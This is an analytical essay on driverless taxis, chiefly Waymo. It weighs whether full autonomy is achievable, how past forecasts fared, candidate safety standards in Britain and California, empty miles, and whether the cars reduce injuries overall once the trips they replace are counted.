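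Evidence can also come from sources other than mileage. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, expect formal methods, which use mathematics to check a system's design, to be essential. Their programme includes runtime assurance, in which software monitors the car as it drives and could, in principle, detect when an assumption behind a proof stops holding. As with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, though, such a proof would cover only what its model includes and what the sensors measure correctly.

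A car might be able to drive everywhere before anyone could demonstrate that it can, and a cautious regulator would have to treat it like a car that can't.

### Is Level 5 the right goal?

The third member of the *Wall Street Journal* panel, Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, said that automation develops in steps and that it isn't clear that full automation "everywhere all the time is the ultimate endgame". He compared it with aviation, where engineers made aircraft able to fly through worse and worse turbulence, but crews must still stay within a "safe set" of conditions.

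Sensible drivers wait out an ice storm, and SAE's definition of Level 5 lets a car do the same. A Level 4 car with a very wide operating domain is therefore closer to Level 5 than "all conditions" suggests. It falls short only on trips that a competent person would make and the car would refuse.

How much those trips are worth depends on who owns the car. Suppose someone makes 1,000 trips a year and a Level 4 system can handle 98% of them. A taxi passenger has the nuisance of finding another way to travel 20 times a year. The owner of a car with no steering wheel is stuck 20 times, perhaps far from home, and may have to keep a second car. If the car does have a steering wheel, the owner needs a licence and drives only on those 20 trips, with little practice and probably in bad conditions. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Driverless cars brave mean city streets* makes a similar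 point about cars that "do everything somewhere", which may not be able to take their owner to work one day, to the beach the next and on a 300-mile trip after that.

A Level 4 domain that keeps widening could be worth nearly as much as Level 5 to a taxi company, but considerably less to a family that wants to own one car. Even for taxis, the trips the cars can't make are not spread evenly, because bad weather may stop the whole fleet on the same afternoon. Cruise used to shut down at a hint of fog in San Francisco, where fog is common, and Brooks warns of a "logistical nightmare" if a city comes to depend on taxis that tolerate less bad weather than human drivers do.

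The places left out will also tend to be the same ones year after year. A company will map a dense city before a mountain valley with 300 residents, and may never find the valley worth the cost. Cost could therefore prevent full autonomy even if engineers knew how to build it.

Another possibility is to change the roads. Rajkumar favours sending cars messages about closures and having traffic signals broadcast their state to cars several hundred metres away. He put that distance at more than five to ten times the range of computer vision. In an article that Brooks discusses on his blog, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposed teaching bystanders what to expect from driverless cars, instead of perfecting the cars. Both measures could widen a Level 4 domain. But a car that depended on either would not be fully autonomous, since a competent person can drive without them.

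Zimmer (2017), in *Führt das autonome Fahrzeug zu mehr Sicherheit und Effizienz im Straßenverkehr*, doubts that full automation is worth having. Zimmer expects fully automated traffic to be so fragile that it would probably be less safe and less efficient than a mixture of people and machines. The power cut that stranded Waymos in San Francisco supports the worry about fragility, but the crash record so far does not support the worry about safety. Waymo's service is itself a mixture, since remote assistants and depot workers support the software. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, argued that automation was far more of a hybrid than most people recognised.

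### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts can't settle whether something is possible, but their record shows whose judgement to trust. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made about self-driving cars by about 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018. Chris Urmson, who helped lead Google's early self-driving work before founding Aurora, gave his in a 2019 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really*. The Next Web's 2021 article is an example of the pessimism at that time.

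| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, about 2017 | 18 predictions due by 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | San Francisco had something close by the end of 2024 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 14 cities |
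| Urmson, 2019 | A handful of US cities in 5 to 10 years, everywhere in 30 to 50 | Met early in that range for cities; too soon to tell for the rest |
| The Next Web, 2021 | Areas and whole highways set aside for driverless cars within a few years | Waymo drives in ordinary traffic |

None of the executives' 18 predictions came true, which is good reason to heavily discount the next confident date from a car company. If the predictions were independent, we could be 95% sure that such forecasts come true less than about 15% of the time. But the executives probably influenced one another, so the evidence is weaker than that. The failures show that the industry was too optimistic about dates, though driverless cars could still arrive later.

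Brooks's results also need care, because a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if something happens early. In a field where nearly everything runs late, a pessimist will score well without much insight. The taxi forecast is one of the few that events have threatened to prove wrong. Brooks concedes that San Francisco has a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but adds that it isn't what people expected in 2018, because remote workers help the cars. Waymo also chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

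Those qualifications are fair, but they must apply to both sides. If "driverless" means without any human help, Brooks's 2032 forecast still stands and the executives were as wrong as he says. If it means only that the passenger sees no driver, Brooks was eight years too pessimistic, and some of the executives' predictions may have come true late. Urmson's forecast does well under the second definition, perhaps because he expected driverless cars in a handful of cities decades before they were everywhere.

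The forecast about 50 cities is the next one that can be clearly tested. In January 2026, when Waymo served five cities and planned five more, Brooks wrote that it would have to reach ten and then quintuple in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo grew 2.8-fold in 2026, to 14 cities, so it would now need to grow about 3.6-fold in 2027.

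## Is being safer than human drivers enough to count as beneficial?

If Waymo spreads to 50 cities, regulators will have to decide how safe its cars need to be and whether a low crash rate is reason enough to welcome them. The benefit of a driverless taxi also depends on how much traffic it adds, whose trips and jobs it replaces, and how often it blocks an ambulance.

### Candidate standards

The lowest standard with serious support is that a driverless car should be safer than the average human driver. This is less demanding than it sounds, because drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate. If they drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful drivers, the average crash rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the careful driver's rate. A car that crashes 10% less often than this average would still crash about 30% more often than a careful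 driver.

Britain has chosen a higher bar. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law already judges people's driving by that standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. The department's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft principles and the reasoning behind them. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

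The draft principles describe behaviour and set no target crash rate. A car should follow the Highway Code, adapt to the weather, respond to instructions from emergency services and drive itself only within the limits its makers designed it for. The department rejected a numerical target because British trials will be too small to give a statistically significant result, and because crash figures arrive only after the minister has approved the car. That decision is sound, because measuring even the rate of injury crashes takes many miles of driving. But a car could pass a test of its behaviour and still crash more often than people do, so the Act also requires the government to report every year on how the fleet performs. BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, expects the final version of the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

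Some people want driverless cars to be many times safer than human drivers. Reimer told Sataua that if the companies are going to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". The British department decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody could define or measure one, and partly because it would delay cars that might save lives.

The last possible standard is that a car should pose no unreasonable risk. California's Department of Motor Vehicles must be satisfied of this before it issues a permit, and a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving combines it with the careful-and-competent test. Unlike a crash rate, this standard can apply to a single situation. Waymo's record looks very different depending on which standard a regulator picks.

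| Standard | Waymo's record against it |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Met for injury crashes on city streets |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Probably met for injury crashes, though nobody has measured careful drivers' rate; not met in behaviour around school buses and closed lanes |
| Many times safer | About 5 times safer for injury crashes and 20 times for serious injuries; unknown for deaths |
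| No unreasonable risk in any situation | Not met on freeways, in the California regulator's judgement |

### What the public asks for

Surveys give only a rough idea of how much safer people want the cars to be. When the British government proposed the careful-and-competent standard in an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and several wanted a higher standard. In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. The consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many people it surveyed, but that a safety level above careful and competent could significantly raise public support.

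American polls measure how worried people are about driverless cars more than how safe they think the cars need to be. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, so many people may care more about having somebody check the cars than about a particular crash rate. Most are also judging something they haven't tried, since only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

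### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against a high safety standard comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modelled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Launch early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
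| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. The number of lives saved in a year is $D \times s \times e$, where $D$ is the number of deaths there would otherwise be, $s$ is the driverless share of miles and $e$ is how much safer those miles are. With 40,000 deaths, a 2% share and cars 10% safer, that is 80 lives a year. With an 80% share and cars 90% safer, it is 28,800. Launching early saves very few lives at first, but it brings forward the years when it saves many.

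By the same arithmetic, how safe the cars are at launch hardly matters. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause about 80 extra deaths a year at a 2% share, a tiny number compared with 26,000. Kalra and Groves did not propose launching such cars, but a regulator who looked only at the total could justify it, even though the people killed would have had no say in the decision.

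The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions. RAND says that users must supply their own assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, because the model does not predict either. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn mainly by driving more miles. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

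So far, events have followed neither scenario. Waymo's injury record is already close to what the report considers nearly perfect, and the company achieved it with a few thousand taxis instead of mass sales. A demanding standard might therefore have delayed Waymo by much less than 20 years, but it could still hold back a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

Kalra thought driverless cars should launch when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes each shut down a company's driverless programme. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a woman in 2023.

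### A good average and a bad habit

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should be compared with people but rejects using overall statistics to do it. In an exchange with a reader of his newsletter, he wrote that it will be years before anyone knows how safe the cars are at scale, that Waymo overstates its results, and that even good results from Waymo would not apply to other companies. Meanwhile, he expects society to judge the cars incident by incident, even if that is not the best approach "on a purely utilitarian basis". In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, he objected that the companies want "a social license to break rules in dangerous ways" in return for a promise to save lives one day.

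The reader, who agreed that Waymo had to fix its school-bus problem, asked whether it wouldn't be worth accepting a car that is worse in a few rare situations if it causes many fewer deaths overall. He added that most people, whose driving the cars would replace, commit ten or more moving violations a day.

Koopman seems too sceptical about Waymo's injury record, because the Insurance Institute, which is independent of the company, also found a large advantage over human drivers on city streets. But his argument can stand even if Waymo's cars are safer on average. A hospital with an excellent survival rate still has to fix the ward where nurses keep mixing up two drugs, because it can do so without worsening its results elsewhere. Waymo could likewise have kept its cars away from schools when the buses were running. Streetsblog NYC reports that the company refused to halt operations around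 schools.

Restricting driverless cars can lead to more injuries if it puts people back into human-driven cars. At the institute's rates of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, each million miles moved back to human drivers would add about 1.2 injury crashes. If keeping Waymos away from schools moved 100,000 miles a month to human drivers, there would be roughly one more injury crash every eight months. Most people would probably accept that to protect children getting off a bus. Nobody can make the same estimate for the freeway order, because there is no published crash rate for driverless cars on freeways.

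The average can also improve while risk shifts from one group to another. If driverless cars prevented 100 injuries to drivers but caused five more to road workers, total injuries would fall by 95, yet the road workers would still have a legitimate complaint. Under Britain's draft principles, the cars should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A regulator can ask for both a good average and a minimum standard in each situation, though the minimum standard is much harder to check.

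### California's rules of April 2026

Until this year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was badly equipped to enforce a minimum standard in particular situations. It could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not formally impose anything milder. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April that let the department limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The department can also cut their hours or require a test driver on board. The November order, which took Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets, is the kind of partial limit that the old rules did not provide for.

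Emergency officials can now tell companies electronically to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. From 1 July 2026, police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The company has 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer thought the car was a clear danger. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence. The notices, however, carry no set penalty, and it is unclear what the department will do with them, according to the California State Assembly paper.

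Before launch, a company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Those distances are too short to reveal much about crash rates. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would put the upper bound at 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate on Waymo's streets. More usefully, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to describe its safety case and the evidence for it, and allows the department to bring in outside experts to review it. The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain.

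The rules also replace reports of test drivers taking over with reports of miles driven, system failures and "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Nearly all of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended when the car drove on by itself, so they would not appear in the new reports. Nor would a car that blocked a fire engine for several minutes and then moved by itself.

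The same rules allow driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds in California after 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, are suing to overturn that part, arguing that the department adopted it through a flawed process and that trucks up to 16 times heavier are more dangerous (Teamsters, 2026). Waymo's injury record doesn't show how dangerous driverless trucks would be, because none of the data comes from trucks.

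### Empty cars

Driverless taxis drive empty between passengers, and nobody benefits from those miles. California requires taxi companies to report them. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles. Only 53.6% of the miles had a passenger aboard. This share rose from 36% as the service grew, but had levelled off at 55% to 57% by the second half of 2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the period, partly because a larger fleet usually has a car nearby.

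Human taxi drivers also drive empty. The Hunter College and Open Plans report on New York, as described in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026), found that Waymos in California travel 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. For each passenger mile, a Waymo therefore drives 1.71 miles in total and an Uber 1.49, so replacing an Uber trip with a Waymo trip adds about 15% to the miles driven. (The researchers withdrew the report's crash comparison, but these figures are a separate calculation.)

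Empty driving could be a bigger problem in New York than in California. Waymo's cars spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and kerb space is scarce in New York. The report estimates that if that share fell to 25%, the city would have roughly another 62,000 vehicle miles a day. Waymo replied that empty running is falling, that its cars would be a small fraction of the city's for-hire fleet, and that owning the cars gives it every reason to cut empty miles. These points are plausible, though the levelling-off that Abdelhalim found suggests that further reductions may be slow.

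Forecasts of the eventual effect are much larger. Streetsblog USA (2026) describes research warning that empty driverless taxis could as much as double the miles driven in a city. Riggs, in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that this literature rests mostly on simulations and assumed demand. The criticism is fair. The Californian reports now give measured figures for empty miles, but not for whether or how passengers would have travelled without Waymo.

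### The break-even sum

Both extra miles and replaced trips matter for safety, since a safer car that drives much further can still cause more crashes. Suppose $W$ million driverless miles replace $H$ million miles of human driving. At the institute's rates, the change in the number of injury crashes is

$$\Delta = 0.28\,W - 1.49\,H$$

Total injuries fall as long as Waymo's cars drive less than about 5.3 times as far as the cars they replace ($W/H$ < 1.49 ÷ 0.28). Waymo's rate is based on only 14 injury crashes, and its confidence interval gives a break-even ratio between about 3 and 9.

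Driving without passengers falls far short of that limit. A Waymo carries a passenger for 53.6% of its miles, so it drives 1.87 miles for each passenger mile and has 0.28 × 1.87 = 0.52 injury crashes per million passenger miles. That is still 65% fewer than if the passengers had driven themselves. The institute's rate already includes crashes of empty cars, so it needs no further correction here.

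But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, there are no human-driven miles to subtract. The train runs anyway, so the driverless taxi only adds miles to the street. The same is true of a trip the passenger would not otherwise have made.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Injury crashes avoided per million passenger miles | Added by Waymo | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
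| Driven alone | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.97 fewer |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 2.22 | 0.52 | 1.70 fewer |
| Taken a train or bus | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 more |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 more |

The Uber figure includes New York's empty miles and uses the average driver's crash rate, so it is probably too high if professional drivers are safer than most, as Open Plans believes. The train figure would be slightly above zero if enough passengers left for the operator to cut services. Public transport is still far safer than driving. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. If injuries follow the same pattern, a train passenger who switches to Waymo faces about 3.5 times as many injury crashes per mile.

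Some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. If the rest would have taken a train or stayed at home, at least 35% of passenger miles must replace miles that passengers would have driven themselves for injury crashes to fall overall (0.52 ÷ 1.49). Because Waymo's rate is uncertain, this threshold could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

### What driverless taxis replace

No published study has measured which kinds of travel Waymo trips replace, but researchers have measured this for ordinary ride-hailing. One Californian project, reported by 48 Hills, used an app to track the trips of 9,600 people around San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. More than half of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. They most often replaced public transport. If only 45% of Waymo's passenger miles replaced people driving themselves,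 the saving would shrink from 0.97 to 0.15 injury crashes per million passenger miles.

The little evidence about Waymo's customers suggests that they travel more. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers in three Waymo markets who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% over a year, almost the same as the 13.2% fall among people who never used Waymo. But their total ride-hailing trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while everyone else's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. If they had followed the general trend, they would have taken about 20 trips, so Waymo seems to have added roughly five. The sample is small and consists of unusually heavy users who chose to try Waymo, so this is only an association. The receipts also don't show whether the extra rides replaced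 driving, buses or staying at home.

The missing information matters for Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million miles. That number is the difference between Waymo's own injury crashes, about 180, and its human benchmark. It assumes that somebody would otherwise have driven every Waymo mile, including the empty ones. If the Californian share of empty miles applies everywhere, passengers were aboard for about 145 million miles. If all of them had driven themselves instead, they would have had about 550 injury crashes, so Waymo would have prevented around 370. If only half had driven, and the rest had taken trains or stayed at home, it would have prevented around 95. If they had all taken Ubers, the figure would be around 640. Waymo prevents injury crashes in all three cases, but the number varies widely.

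Citywide totals can't settle the question either. Streetsblog NYC notes that San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, despite Waymo's growth. Chance alone would make the yearly total vary by about 54, far more than this increase of 11. If driverless cars had taken over 2% of the city's driving with 82% fewer injuries, we would expect the total to fall by about 48, which would be hard to detect. In the same article, Zipper warns that people may take so many more car trips that crashes rise overall. On these figures, that is unlikely where Waymo replaces driving, but quite possible where it mostly replaces train trips.

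### Access, jobs and blocked streets

Driverless cars give people who cannot drive another way to get around, a benefit that crash rates don't measure. When Waymo applied to serve more of California, the regulator received 29 supporting responses, including from the National Federation of the Blind of California and the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo's *The results are in* also cites support from the American Association of People with Disabilities. Riders can sound the car's horn to find it and adjust the pickup point as it arrives. Nobody can measure this benefit yet, because no public data show how many trips disabled people take in these cars or how they traveled before. People with no other way to get around also lose the most when Waymo suspends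 service for a storm.

Drivers stand to lose work. San Diego's taxi advisory committee asked the commission to reject Waymo's application because it would eliminate jobs and damage small businesses. The YipitData figures don't show Waymo's early customers cutting back on Uber faster than other people did, but Waymo is still small. It provides more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver completes about 70 rides a week, that is the work of about 7,000 drivers, or fewer if some of the rides are new. Waymo also employs depot workers, probably around a thousand on the earlier estimate, but those jobs will not necessarily go to the drivers who lose theirs.

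Driverless cars that block streets affect people who may never use the service. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told the commission that driverless cars had made unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly paper. The reported stops were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe and fatal injuries happen. The authority thought the true number of stops was much higher, since many happened late at night with few people around. San Diego's transit agency fears that stopped Waymos will block its trolley tracks. Nobody has estimated how many patients have been harmed by ambulance delays, so no comparison of injuries includes this harm.

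Cycling groups are divided over Waymo. The California Bicycle Coalition supported its expansion, while Christopher White, who runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, told Streetsblog NYC that Waymos pull into bike lanes "all the time" to pick people up. He said the company had told advocates that respecting the lanes was too high a bar because customers expect to get out there. One cyclist is suing after a passenger getting out of a Waymo in a bike lane hit them with the door.

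### Who gains and who carries the risk

Passengers benefit most clearly because they get a ride and a lower risk of injury. Other road users, especially pedestrians, are also safer if Waymo replaces human driving. The remaining harm falls largely on people who didn't choose the service: road crews, children near school buses, passengers on delayed buses, and drivers who lose income. Passengers also trust the cars more than other road users do. In a University of California, Berkeley survey cited by the Assembly paper, 72.5% of people riding in driverless cars trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers.

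The way regulators divide their work makes it hard to weigh these groups against each other. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles judges whether the cars are safe on the road, and the commission's staff check the plan for protecting passengers. The staff approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026 and set aside San Diego's objections about jobs, blocked tracks and local control as outside their remit. A separate rulemaking is considering broader policy. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), from NACTO, an association of city transport departments, says that cities have few or no tools to steer the companies and rarely see the data they would need.

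Open Plans proposes fees, licences that control the size of the fleet, and limits on driverless taxis in dense areas with good public transport. The break-even calculation gives some support to the limits, because a Waymo is most likely to replace a train there. In a city where nearly everyone drives, the same limits would mostly keep people in more dangerous cars.
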